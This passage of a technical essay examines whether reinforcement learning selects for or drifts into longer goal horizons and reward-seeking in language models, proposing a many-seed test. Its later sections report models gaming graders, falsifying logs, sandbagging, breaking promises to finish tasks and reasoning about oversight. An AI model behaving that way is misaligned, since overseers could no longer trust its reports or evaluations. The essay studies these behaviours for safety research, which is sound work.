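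Gaming could also take off without the horizon getting longer. In the toy discount model, an impatient model could start to game because it began to care less about its present goal, even if its discount factor stayed the same. And *Physics of RL* counts models that want reward for its own sake as reward-seekers, so the reward-seekers that win in its simulations could all have short horizons.

Bronson Schoen, who studies scheming at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quotes an experiment from an August risk report by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic trained an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 on a large and varied set of real reward hacks. The resulting model sought reward within the current episode, including by harmful or deceptive means, but did not appear to have started seeking reward beyond it. This is one model, and its training rewarded hacking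 directly, but its reward-seeking grew without any visible lengthening of its goal horizon.

### Finding a hidden direction from a random start

A horizon might also depend on a direction in weight space that the model has barely begun to move along. *Online Stochastic Gradient Descent on Non-Convex Losses from High-Dimensional Inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) proved how many samples SGD needs to find one hidden direction. The learner's weights form a vector of length 1 in d dimensions, and each step uses one fresh sample. The average loss depends only on m, the cosine between the weights and the hidden direction. At a random start, m is about 1/√d, or 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions, so the initial weights contain almost no information about the hidden direction.

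The difficulty depends on how flat the loss is around m = 0. The information exponent k is the power of the first nonzero term in the expansion of the loss around that point. Near the start, the loss falls as m^k and the push towards the hidden direction is proportional to m^(k−1). The table gives the number of samples SGD needs to escape the flat region, ignoring constant factors.

| Information exponent | Push near the start | Samples needed | With d = 1,000 |
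|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant | d | 1,000 |
| 2 | proportional to m | d·log d | 7,000 |
| 3 | proportional to m² | d² | 1 million |
| 4 | proportional to m³ | d³ | 1 billion |

For any exponent k of 3 or more, the sample count is d^(k−1). With far fewer samples, the cosine stays near zero. Guaranteeing success takes somewhat more samples than the table shows, by a factor of log d for exponent 2 and (log d)² for higher exponents. For exponents of 3 or more, the count agrees with the (σ/s)² rule from the case for selection, applied to the slope at the start. That slope is about d^(−(k−1)/2), and one over its square is d^(k−1).

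Once m is well above zero, SGD needs only about d more samples, regardless of the exponent. In simulations with d = 3,000 and an exponent of 3, the researchers used 90 million samples for runs from random starts and 1.5 million for runs that started at m = 0.5. The runs from random starts took widely different paths through the flat region, while the runs from m = 0.5 all stayed close to the path of the average gradient.

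Under plain SGD, the probability p of a rare behaviour grows at a rate proportional to p², just as m grows at a rate proportional to m² when the exponent is 3. But the theorem covers noise that stays the same size when m is tiny, whereas the noise on a rare behaviour can shrink with p, which makes escape much easier.

If the reward from gaming is proportional to awareness times horizon, and both start near zero, the reward is flat near the start, with an exponent of 2. If gaming also needs a third ingredient that starts near zero, such as the ability to plan far ahead, the exponent would be 3. The reward in the toy discount model is far flatter, since it grows with the discount factor raised to the power 1,000. These comparisons are loose, because the theorem covers one hidden direction and a random start, while reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model that may already have some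 awareness and patience.

### When early noise decides the outcome

If the slope is positive all the way and the advantage lasts, noise mostly changes when the behaviour takes off. In the middle row of the learning-rate table, luck typically doubles or halves p, so take-off comes after roughly 500 to 2,000 updates. Nearly every model gets there in a run of 10,000 updates. But if the run ends after 1,000 updates, or corrections to the model's goal remove the advantage at that point, whether the behaviour takes off depends on luck.

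Noise also matters more when the slope starts out negative, as in Wheaton's objection that the first step towards a longer horizon brings no benefit. Ben Arous and colleagues note that if the first term in the loss has the wrong sign, SGD doesn't escape in any number of samples that is a power of d. The slope can also be negative only temporarily. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a problem in which the parameter for the best action keeps falling until the learner has made progress in other situations. If training on other tasks does the same to a longer horizon, the longer horizon may be almost gone by the time it would help.

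Chance matters most when rival motives earn the same reward, because the first to take off removes the others' advantage. A desire for reward itself and a longer horizon could be such rivals. But noise can determine which one wins only if they start out about equally common. If one is 100 times as common, their log-odds differ by 4.6, while noise in the middle row typically shifts each by about 0.7. The more common motive would then win in nearly every run, so the outcome would depend on what pretraining left in the model.

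## Do unselected traits really wander during training?

The argument for drift depends on minibatch noise continuing to change a trait even when reward does not depend on it. Researchers have studied this kind of change in image classifiers and in networks simple enough to analyse exactly. None of them measured a goal, so any conclusion about goal horizons is an inference from their results.

### Movement after performance levels off

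Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, resumed the training of five image classifiers that had already converged on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They ran ten more passes over the data, about 50,000 updates, with the settings from the end of the original training. Performance had levelled off, but the weights kept moving. Each update moved them by about the same distance, and the squared distance from the starting point grew as a power of the number of updates k:

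squared distance ∝ k^c

For an ordinary random walk c is 1, and for a constant push it is 2.

The classifiers have no single value of c. The fitted exponent rose with the length of the trajectory, at a diminishing rate, and also depended on the training settings. Kunin and colleagues tested the effect of the settings by training one of the classifiers, ResNet-18, for two more passes while varying one setting at a time: the learning rate from 10^-5 to 10^-3, the batch size from 32 to 1,024, and the momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, from 0.8 to 0.99. Changing any one of them could shift the exponent into a different regime. A higher learning rate lowered the exponent because the weights oscillated more, so successive moves partly undid each other.

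According to the theory in the same work, noise alone can produce an exponent above 1 when successive steps stay correlated for a long time, so the exponent can't distinguish selection from drift.

To explain the movement, Kunin and colleagues assume that the noise along each direction in weight space is proportional to the curvature ρ of the loss there, meaning how sharply the loss bends upwards. With weight decay λ, the settled variance along a direction is then

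variance ∝ ρ/(ρ + λ)

Where ρ is much larger than λ, every direction ends up with about the same spread. ResNet-18 fits this prediction. Its path covered two directions about equally, although one was six times as sharply curved as the other. But if the loss is completely flat along a direction, ρ is zero and so is the noise. A horizon along such a direction would not move, but the case for drift needs it to wander. Kunin and colleagues call their simplifications strong. They compared only directions among the 30 most sharply curved, so the prediction for flat directions is untested.

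### Wandering among equally good solutions

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023) give a more detailed account of flat directions in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*. They wanted to explain representational drift, in which the brain's response to something, such as a smell, changes over weeks while the animal still recognises it.

Their network passes n numbers through a larger hidden layer and is trained to reproduce them. It only multiplies by weights, with no nonlinear steps. If the first layer rotates the hidden activity and the second layer reverses the rotation, the output does not change. Infinitely many settings of the weights therefore share the lowest possible loss, and together they form a curved surface in weight space.

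Pashakhanloo and Koulakov split each update into a part across this surface and a part along it. The loss rises on both sides of the surface, so the gradient pulls the weights back and they only fluctuate within a narrow band. Nothing pulls them back when they move along the surface, so those movements add up to a random walk.

This walk is very slow. When the weights are exactly on the surface, the gradient from every single sample has no component along it. Noise first has to knock the weights off the surface, and only then does the next sample push them along it, in proportion to how far off they are. For random inputs, the rate at which the hidden activity for a given input rotates is

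D = η³ · γ⁴ · (n−1)(n+2) / (16(1−γ))

where η is the learning rate and γ the strength of the weight decay. Two factors of η come from squaring the size of an update, and the third comes from the variance of the fluctuations off the surface. Halving the learning rate makes the walk eight times slower. In some of their simulations η was 0.005, γ was 0.04 and n was 10. With those values the formula gives about 2×10^-12 per update, so the activity would need some 200 billion updates to turn by about one radian.

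The hidden activity for an input also turns more slowly when that input appears more often in training. If one input makes up half of all samples, its hidden activity turns at 46% of the rate for the others in their approximation for large n, though the activity for the others turns faster than it would without the frequent input.

*Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) later identified a source of the noise. It studies four kinds of network, two of them with learning rules modelled on the brain, whose inputs mix what the task needs with material the network has learned to ignore. In the simplest network, after convergence, a sample causes an update only if it contains both relevant and irrelevant material. The ignored material therefore keeps disturbing the weights that handle the relevant part.

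In three of the networks the drift stopped when there was nothing left to ignore. Pashakhanloo checked this on images of handwritten digits, each reduced to 20 numbers. As the layer that represents the digits widened, drift first sped up and then fell to zero once the layer could hold all 20. The fourth network, which learns from given answers, kept a baseline rate:

rate ∝ (k−1) · (k + 2 + (n−k)·v/2)

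Here k is the number of input dimensions the task needs, n is the total number, and v is the variance of the irrelevant ones. If the task needs 10 dimensions out of 1,000 and v is 0.1, the irrelevant dimensions make the drift about five times as fast. A language model's input contains a lot of material that is irrelevant to any one answer, so it should produce plenty of this noise.

In Pashakhanloo's equations, noise added straight to the weights moves the network along the surface directly, without first pushing it off the surface. The one-number model in the case for drift treats minibatch noise as if it acted this way, and the two-layer results suggest that this could greatly overstate the effect of minibatch noise.

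In the earlier example, plain SGD took about 70 million updates to move the horizon from g = 0.9 to g = 0.98 by chance. If noise instead reaches the horizon only through a fluctuation in one other direction, with a variance equal to the temperature of 7×10^-8, a rough calculation puts the random walk at about 10^15 updates. If a million independent directions contribute, it takes about a billion. In both cases, a horizon that wanders only in this indirect way would hardly move in a real run.

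### Noise that fades as a skill is learned

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov studied a network that had finished learning. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) examines the noise during learning. Its networks are also linear but can have many layers, and are trained to copy a fixed target made of several independent patterns of different strengths.

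Let s be the strength of a pattern in the target and w its strength in the network so far, so that the network has fully learned the pattern when w = s. For a network with L layers and batches of B samples, the variance that noise adds to w per unit of training time is

(η/B) · L² · (2(s−w)² + u²) · w^(4(L−1)/L)

The term u² is the variance of any label noise, which is randomness in the training answers. Without label noise, the gradient noise is zero when w = s, because a network that answers every sample correctly gets a zero gradient from each one. The table gives the gradient noise for two layers and s = 1, with u² = 0.1, the value in one of their experiments.

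| Share of the pattern learned | Noise with exact labels, in units of η/B | Noise with noisy labels, in units of η/B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.40 |

In the experiments, the strength of the strongest pattern ended almost exactly on target when labels were exact. With noisy labels, its final values formed a rough bell curve around the target, although Corlouer and colleagues suspect that this spread would disappear in a long enough run. Label noise makes a learned skill fluctuate, but the skill doesn't wander away because the gradient keeps pulling w back towards s.

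The first row matters more for a trait that training has never built up. When the network has only 1% of a pattern, noise barely changes it, whether or not the labels are exact. Rare behaviours in reinforcement learning are similar, because the noise on them shrinks with their probability.

Noise also changed how long learning took more than the path it followed. A six-layer network trained with SGD learned five patterns in the same order as one trained on the exact gradient, strongest first, but took longer. The theory covers only linear networks with a small learning rate. Corlouer and colleagues cite other work in which noise does change what a network learns, for instance by pulling weights towards zero until some neurons become redundant, which acts as an implicit prior rather than as drift.

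### Whether noisy rewards act like noisy labels

Reinforcement learning has no labels, but its rewards can be random too, as when a grader rejects a correct answer or an attempt at a task succeeds by luck. Corlouer and colleagues do not cover this case, so the comparison here is an inference from the policy-gradient rule.

As with rare behaviours, the noise on a choice between two equally rewarded actions is proportional to p(1−p), where p is the probability of one of them. The noise is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to 1/250 of that by the time the model takes one action 99.9% of the time, however erratic the grader is. Reward noise therefore fades as the model stops varying its choice, unlike label noise in a linear network, which keeps its full strength after the network has learned the pattern. Reward noise can take the place of label noise only for choices that the model still makes at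 random.

GRPO removes more of the noise by comparing attempts within a group. If all eight attempts at a prompt earn the same reward, none is above the group's average and the prompt causes no update. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time produces such a group in 43% of cases, and one that solves it 99% of the time does so in 92%. A faulty grader brings noise back. If it rejects 5% of correct answers at random, a third of the groups from a perfect model contain a false difference in reward, and the update reinforces whatever happened to distinguish the accepted answers.

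Even late in training, a language model still has many choices that aren't settled, such as how to phrase an answer or which of two good methods to try first. Reward noise can keep shifting these choices indefinitely. In Geodesic's simulations, for example, behaviour drifted as well as weights, and two equally rewarded behaviours ended up in different mixtures in different runs.

### A test of neutral drift

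Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, looked for drift in individual weights. They trained a network with 83 parameters to classify irises into three species using four measurements of each flower. When they started two copies from weights differing by at most 10^-8, the copies moved steadily apart during training although their losses stayed the same.

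One explanation was that many weights don't matter and so wander freely. Setting single weights to zero after training supported the first part, since for many of them the loss hardly changed. To test whether the weights wander, Danovski and colleagues compared each weight's net displacement, relative to the size of its starting value, with the total distance it had travelled. A weight on a random walk of 10,000 equal steps typically travels about 100 times as far as its net displacement. They found no weights that moved this way. Displacement rose in proportion to distance, as it would if the weights had moved steadily in one direction, and they concluded that simple neutral drift was an unlikely explanation.

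They think it is more likely that the loss function kept pushing the weights outwards. The usual classification loss keeps falling as a network becomes more confident in answers that are already right, so the weights never quite stop growing.

This result is weaker evidence against drift than it seems. Danovski and colleagues used the whole training set for every update, so there was no minibatch noise to drive a random walk. They showed that a small steady push can keep weights moving in directions that look unimportant. Someone who saw only the two copies separating could easily have mistaken this for drift.

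### From moving weights to a moving horizon

A model's weights can change a lot without changing what the model does. In the two-layer network, rotating the hidden layer leaves the output the same for every input, including inputs that never appear in training. If a language model's weights wandered only in this way, its goal horizon would not change, because the model would make the same choices in every situation.

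Pashakhanloo found something similar in a nonlinear network that tracks a position on a ring. Between 1.25 million and 5 million updates, its hidden neurons came to respond to different positions, but the similarity between the network's responses to any two positions stayed stable. A researcher who measured a model's goal horizon by reading one fixed set of neurons could therefore record a change even if the model's goals had stayed the same.

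Gradient noise can also have no effect on a horizon. Suppose that some weights affect only how the model would trade coins now against coins next year, and that no training task offers this trade. Changing those weights wouldn't change any action the model takes in training, so every sample's policy-gradient update along them would be zero, and so would the noise. Weight decay would slowly shrink them, but they wouldn't wander.

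For the horizon to drift, then, the weights that set it must also affect what the model does in training, without changing average reward. A habit of mentioning long-term consequences in answers might be one example. Graders could be indifferent to the habit on average, while individual answers with and without it happen to score differently. The same weights might also influence how much those consequences count in the model's decisions. If the habit changed average reward even slightly, training would also push those weights steadily in one direction.

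There would also have to be no strong force pulling the horizon back, and the run would have to be long enough for the noise to move it a meaningful distance.

The analyses of noise above cover SGD, with or without momentum, and the brain-inspired rules, so they may not hold for Adam. Adam divides each weight's updates by the recent size of its gradients, which could restore drift in a weight that does little except set the horizon, provided its gradients stay well above the small constant ε. A weight that also affects other behaviour already has larger gradients, so Adam would leave the noise along the horizon direction about as weak, relative to everything else, as SGD does.

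## What trained models show, and a test that would separate selection from drift

No published study appears to have followed a language model's goal horizon through training. In related work, researchers have measured how finished models choose between money now and money later, and how much a model's behaviour depends on reward and grading as training goes on.

### Choosing between sooner and later

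The usual method comes from behavioural economics. Researchers offer a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later, vary the amounts and delays, and fit a curve to the choices. For people, a hyperbolic curve fits well. On this curve, an amount x after a delay d is worth x/(1 + k·d), so a sum loses half its value after a delay of 1/k.

The results for language models conflict. *LLM economicus?* (2024) reports that every model tested discounted the future more steeply than people do, over delays from a month to 50 years. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models discounted less steeply than people, with a discount rate, k, below 0.005, against about 0.013 for people. If k is a rate per day, as is usual for the questionnaire used, a sum loses half its value after about 77 days for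 people and after more than 200 for the models.

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, tested how far instructions could shift models' time preferences. They gave 12 models a list of eight choices, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked each model for the first question where it would choose to wait. The answer implied a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95. They then told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented. This could change the factor by at most 0.33, and only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, came close to that. GPT-4o shifted in the opposite direction to the instructions, Grok-3 gave the same answer to every prompt, and a small Llama model gave scattered answers to the same question.

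Some models may have no stable time preference to measure. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models did not show the expected pattern of favoring waiting more when the premium is larger and less when the delay is longer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, which has about four billion weights, a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time, yet the model chose the larger one 47–53% of the time. Its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Of 29 other models, only large commercial ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

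The case for selection depends partly on the shape of the discount curve. *Utility Engineering* (2025) compared models' preferences between $1,000 now and other sums up to five years later, and found that hyperbolic curves fit larger models better and exponential curves fit them worse. The toy discount model uses an exponential curve, which is why its reward slope vanishes at short horizons. At g = 0.9, a payoff 1,000 episodes away keeps about 10^-46 of its value. Under a hyperbolic curve that also halves a payoff's value after seven episodes, the same payoff keeps 0.7%.

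With the toy model's other settings unchanged, doubling that model's patience raises its chance of gaming from 1.95% to 2.12%. If gaming is worth 2% of the reward, σ is 1 and training adjusts the logarithm of the horizon, the push would match the noise after about a billion samples, instead of more than 10^85. The flat region may therefore be partly due to the exponential curve. But these curves describe answers to questions about money, and a model's own goals, if it has any, might not follow them.

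### What steering can show

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the preference inside Qwen3-4B. They copied one component's activity from a run with one time horizon into a run with another and checked whether the choice changed. Using this and three other methods, they traced the preference to layers 17 to 35. In those layers, horizons from seconds to centuries formed ordered clusters. Just before the model began its answer, this graded information collapsed into a preference for either short or long.

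Adding a vector to the model's internal activity while it ran, a technique called activation steering, also shifted the preference. At the best setting, the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one rose by a factor of about 3.4.

Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, did this in more detail with Qwen3-32B. They averaged the model's activity over long-term answers to 400 questions, did the same for short-term answers, and used the difference as their direction. They then asked the model to choose between one sum now and another after a delay of between an hour and ten years. The multiplier in the table is how many times larger the delayed sum had to be for the model to be indifferent.

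| Steering strength | Indifference multiplier | Share of answers choosing to wait |
|---|---|---|
| −128 (towards short-term) | 8.34 | 36.3% |
| 0 | 2.67 | 54.7% |
| +128 (towards long-term) | 1.12 | 80.4% |

As a control, Mráz and Shenk steered along random directions of the same length. This changed the multiplier less and did not consistently raise or lower it.

These results weaken part of Carlsmith's doubt that small changes could lengthen a model's horizon. A training update that made one layer add a little of this vector to its output should have nearly the same effect as weak steering, so small weight changes can probably shift a stated time preference gradually. Neither team measured whether each step would also raise the reward. The strongest steering was also large, at 36–63% of the typical size of the activations it altered.

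The direction may not represent time horizon alone, either. Mráz and Shenk point out that long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and strategic, so steering could change an answer's style as well as its time horizon. Steering might also change the advice a model gives a user about money without changing what the model itself would pursue.

In one of their experiments, on a travel-planning benchmark, moderate steering towards the long term made the plans more sensible. Steering towards the short term made them worse, and very strong long-term steering also lowered the score. If the same holds for weight updates, training a model to plan better would lengthen its horizon as a side effect.

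### Reasoning about reward during training

There is better evidence about change during training for a related disposition, metagaming, which means reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model has been given. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined checkpoints of o3 taken during reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no environments of that kind. Metagaming in general also rose in tests of engineering skill. In one test it rose steadily while the length of the reasoning barely changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain that increase.

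The trend did not continue in every test after OpenAI finished training the model, including its safety training. In Log Falsification, the model is under pressure to falsify records. The Impossible Coding Task checks whether the model falsely claims to have finished. In Sandbagging QA, the model learns that a high score will block its deployment.

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released model | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released model |
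|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| Sandbagging QA | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

OpenAI could not tell whether the model in Log Falsification had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar rise and fall that Bharadwaj and Kirk traced in the open model OLMo 3. Explicit remarks about being evaluated were rare through pretraining, became more common with training on example answers, less common with training on preferences between answers, and more common again with reinforcement learning. Counting such remarks is therefore an unreliable way to track a disposition.

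Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, avoided this problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by measuring behaviour instead. They trained copies of each o3 checkpoint on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task in which they had to promise not to use a tool they needed.

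At a late checkpoint, the model broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. At an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across four checkpoints and 14 coding tests, the grader's influence on coding style also trended upwards. The model's choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little, which suggests that it wasn't simply becoming more responsive to whatever the documents taught it.

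This looks more like selection than drift, although one run isn't enough to be sure. Højmark and colleagues put the probability that the average grader effect rose between the early and late checkpoints at almost 1, but that figure accounts for the sampling of test answers, not for differences between training runs. Under pure drift, half of all runs would end with a higher value than they started with, and one in eight would rise at each of the three steps between four checkpoints. The stronger evidence is that OpenAI also saw more metagaming in newer training runs, and that the effect grew in two other models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks where cheating earned reward. In one of these, the shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. One would expect these results if following the grader earns reward in many environments, as in the toy model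 of reward-seeking.

None of this measures the goal horizon. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking is as broad as the toy model's, so a model that cares only about the present episode and a schemer planning a decade ahead could produce the same numbers.

### A test with many seeds

A direct test would be to train many copies of one model from the same checkpoint, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the data and the answers the model samples, and to measure each copy's horizon at several checkpoints. In the one-number model, every copy receives the same steady push and its own random noise, so the average change across copies estimates the push and the spread estimates the noise. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a related result for networks trained by small random mutations,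 which are equivalent to gradient descent on the loss when averaged over independent runs.

Selection predicts a shared shift that grows in proportion to the number of updates, while drift predicts no shared shift and a spread that grows with the square root of that number. If the horizon is frozen, both the shift and the spread stay too small to matter. The table gives the predictions for a run four times as long, assuming a constant slope and no restoring pull.

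| What governs the horizon | Shared shift | Spread between copies | Shared shift with the reward advantage removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection for a longer horizon | 4 times as large | 2 times as large | none |
| Drift | none | 2 times as large | none |
| Frozen | none | negligible | none |
| A steady push from other training | 4 times as large | 2 times as large | unchanged |

The test needs a version without the advantage because a shared shift alone could come from something else that training teaches, as in the last row.

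### How many copies

Suppose that the shared shift is half as large as the spread (one standard deviation). Any one copy then has a 69% chance of ending with a longer horizon, compared with 50% under drift, so a single run would reveal very little. The average of n copies has an error equal to the spread divided by √n. To detect a shift of d spreads 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers need

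d·√n ≥ 1.96 + 0.84, so n ≥ (2.80/d)²

For d = 0.5 this gives 32 copies, or 34 when the spread has to be estimated from the same copies. Comparing copies trained with and without the advantage takes about 64 of each, because both averages contain error. Studies of trained models often use three or five seeds. With five seeds, a study can reliably detect only shifts of about 1.7 spreads or more, and with three seeds, only shifts of more than three spreads.

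Using many copies doesn't avoid the sample threshold (σ/s)² from the case for selection. A shift of half the spread appears after a quarter of that many samples, so 32 copies together use about eight times the threshold. If the slope s is a thousandth of the noise σ, each copy needs 250,000 samples and all 32 need eight million.

Errors in measuring the horizon increase the number of copies needed, doubling it if the errors are as large as the true spread. Models' answers about money and time are unstable, so researchers would need to measure each copy many times, with the options in different orders, before calling its horizon frozen.

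### Varying the noise and planting an advantage

Varying the batch size would test the theory. If the number of samples stays the same, the ratio of shift to spread should not change. If the number of updates stays the same, quadrupling the batch size should double the ratio. If quadrupling the batch size doubles the ratio even at a fixed number of samples, that would suggest that a restoring pull has already balanced the push.

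To find the smallest advantage that training selects, researchers could add a small bonus Δ to the reward whenever a model chooses a larger, later payoff in a game, then measure its patience in situations where no bonus applies. In the control group, they would give the same bonus on randomly chosen attempts, which keeps the average reward similar but removes the advantage of choosing the later payoff.

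Suppose the model initially chooses the later payoff half the time and the rest of the reward has a standard deviation of 0.5. If one weight controls only this choice, the formula for rare behaviours gives a threshold of 1/Δ² samples.

| Bonus, as a share of the full reward | Attempts per copy for a shift of half the spread |
|---|---|
| 10% | 25 |
| 1% | 2,500 |
| 0.1% | 250,000 |
| 0.01% | 25 million |

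With 3.3 million attempts, the size of the largest maths run by Wei and colleagues, the smallest detectable bonus would be about 0.03%. In a real network, noise from unrelated skills would raise that figure. If training did not select for bonuses below 0.3%, for example, the noise along the horizon direction would be about ten times what this simple model assumes. The experiment would measure σ for the horizon, which nobody has done.

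Because a planted bonus rewards patience directly, it would show how small an advantage training can select for, but not whether training-gaming gives an advantage of that size.

The test would take 320 runs, 64 for each of the four bonus sizes and 64 for the control. If each run used as much compute as the average language-model run by Wei and colleagues, the total would be about 70,000 GPU-hours, which is considerable but not prohibitive. Smaller models would need far less.

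### The nearest experiments so far

No published experiment appears to have run this test on a goal horizon, but several contain parts of it. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) comes close to applying a deliberate push in a known direction. In it, GPT-2, a small language model, was fine-tuned with five seeds on text that strengthened, weakened or reversed the evidence for a grammatical preference. The strengthened text moved the preference score by 0.73, with a standard deviation of 0.07 between seeds, and the control text moved it by 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The shift from the strengthened text was about ten times its standard deviation, far above the range where selection and drift are hard to tell apart.

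*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) has the design closest to a series of planted advantages. Its experiments varied the mix of political views in the training data over eleven proportions, using five training methods, three models and three seeds. The main result, that training on an unbalanced mix amplified the imbalance, held for all three seeds. Sampling during GRPO has been suggested as one source of the remaining variation, because each model is trained on answers it generates itself, so copies trained on the same data can receive different rewards.

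In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), fine-tuning raised the harmfulness of every model tested, although the training data was not designed to do so. Each combination of model and dataset was run with five seeds, and in the most extreme case the final score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. A shared lengthening of the goal horizon could be a similar side effect of training, which is why the test needs a control group.

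Traits that training doesn't target directly may also vary more between seeds. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that some cognitive biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another, while scores on a general knowledge test varied somewhat less. Averaging over three seeds recovered a pattern of biases close to the original fine-tuned model's.

The square-root rule may fail even where noise is strong. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) tracked how far apart the predictions of models trained with different seeds were during pretraining. The models first converged, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again, though the smaller ones never completed the last phase. Predictions directly affect the loss, so training pulls them back together, but it might not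 do the same to a horizon that it neither rewards nor punishes. If the spread in horizons across models also shrank late in training, something would have to be pulling them back together.

Fixing the seed doesn't remove the randomness either, though researchers can still measure the spread it causes. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites experiments in which runs with every seed fixed still diverged, because of small differences in hardware arithmetic or one tiny change early on. The paper also mentions PolyPythias, a collection of language models pretrained on the same text with different seeds. Measuring time preference in those models would be an inexpensive first step, but they have had no reinforcement learning, so the results could show only how pretraining affects the horizon.
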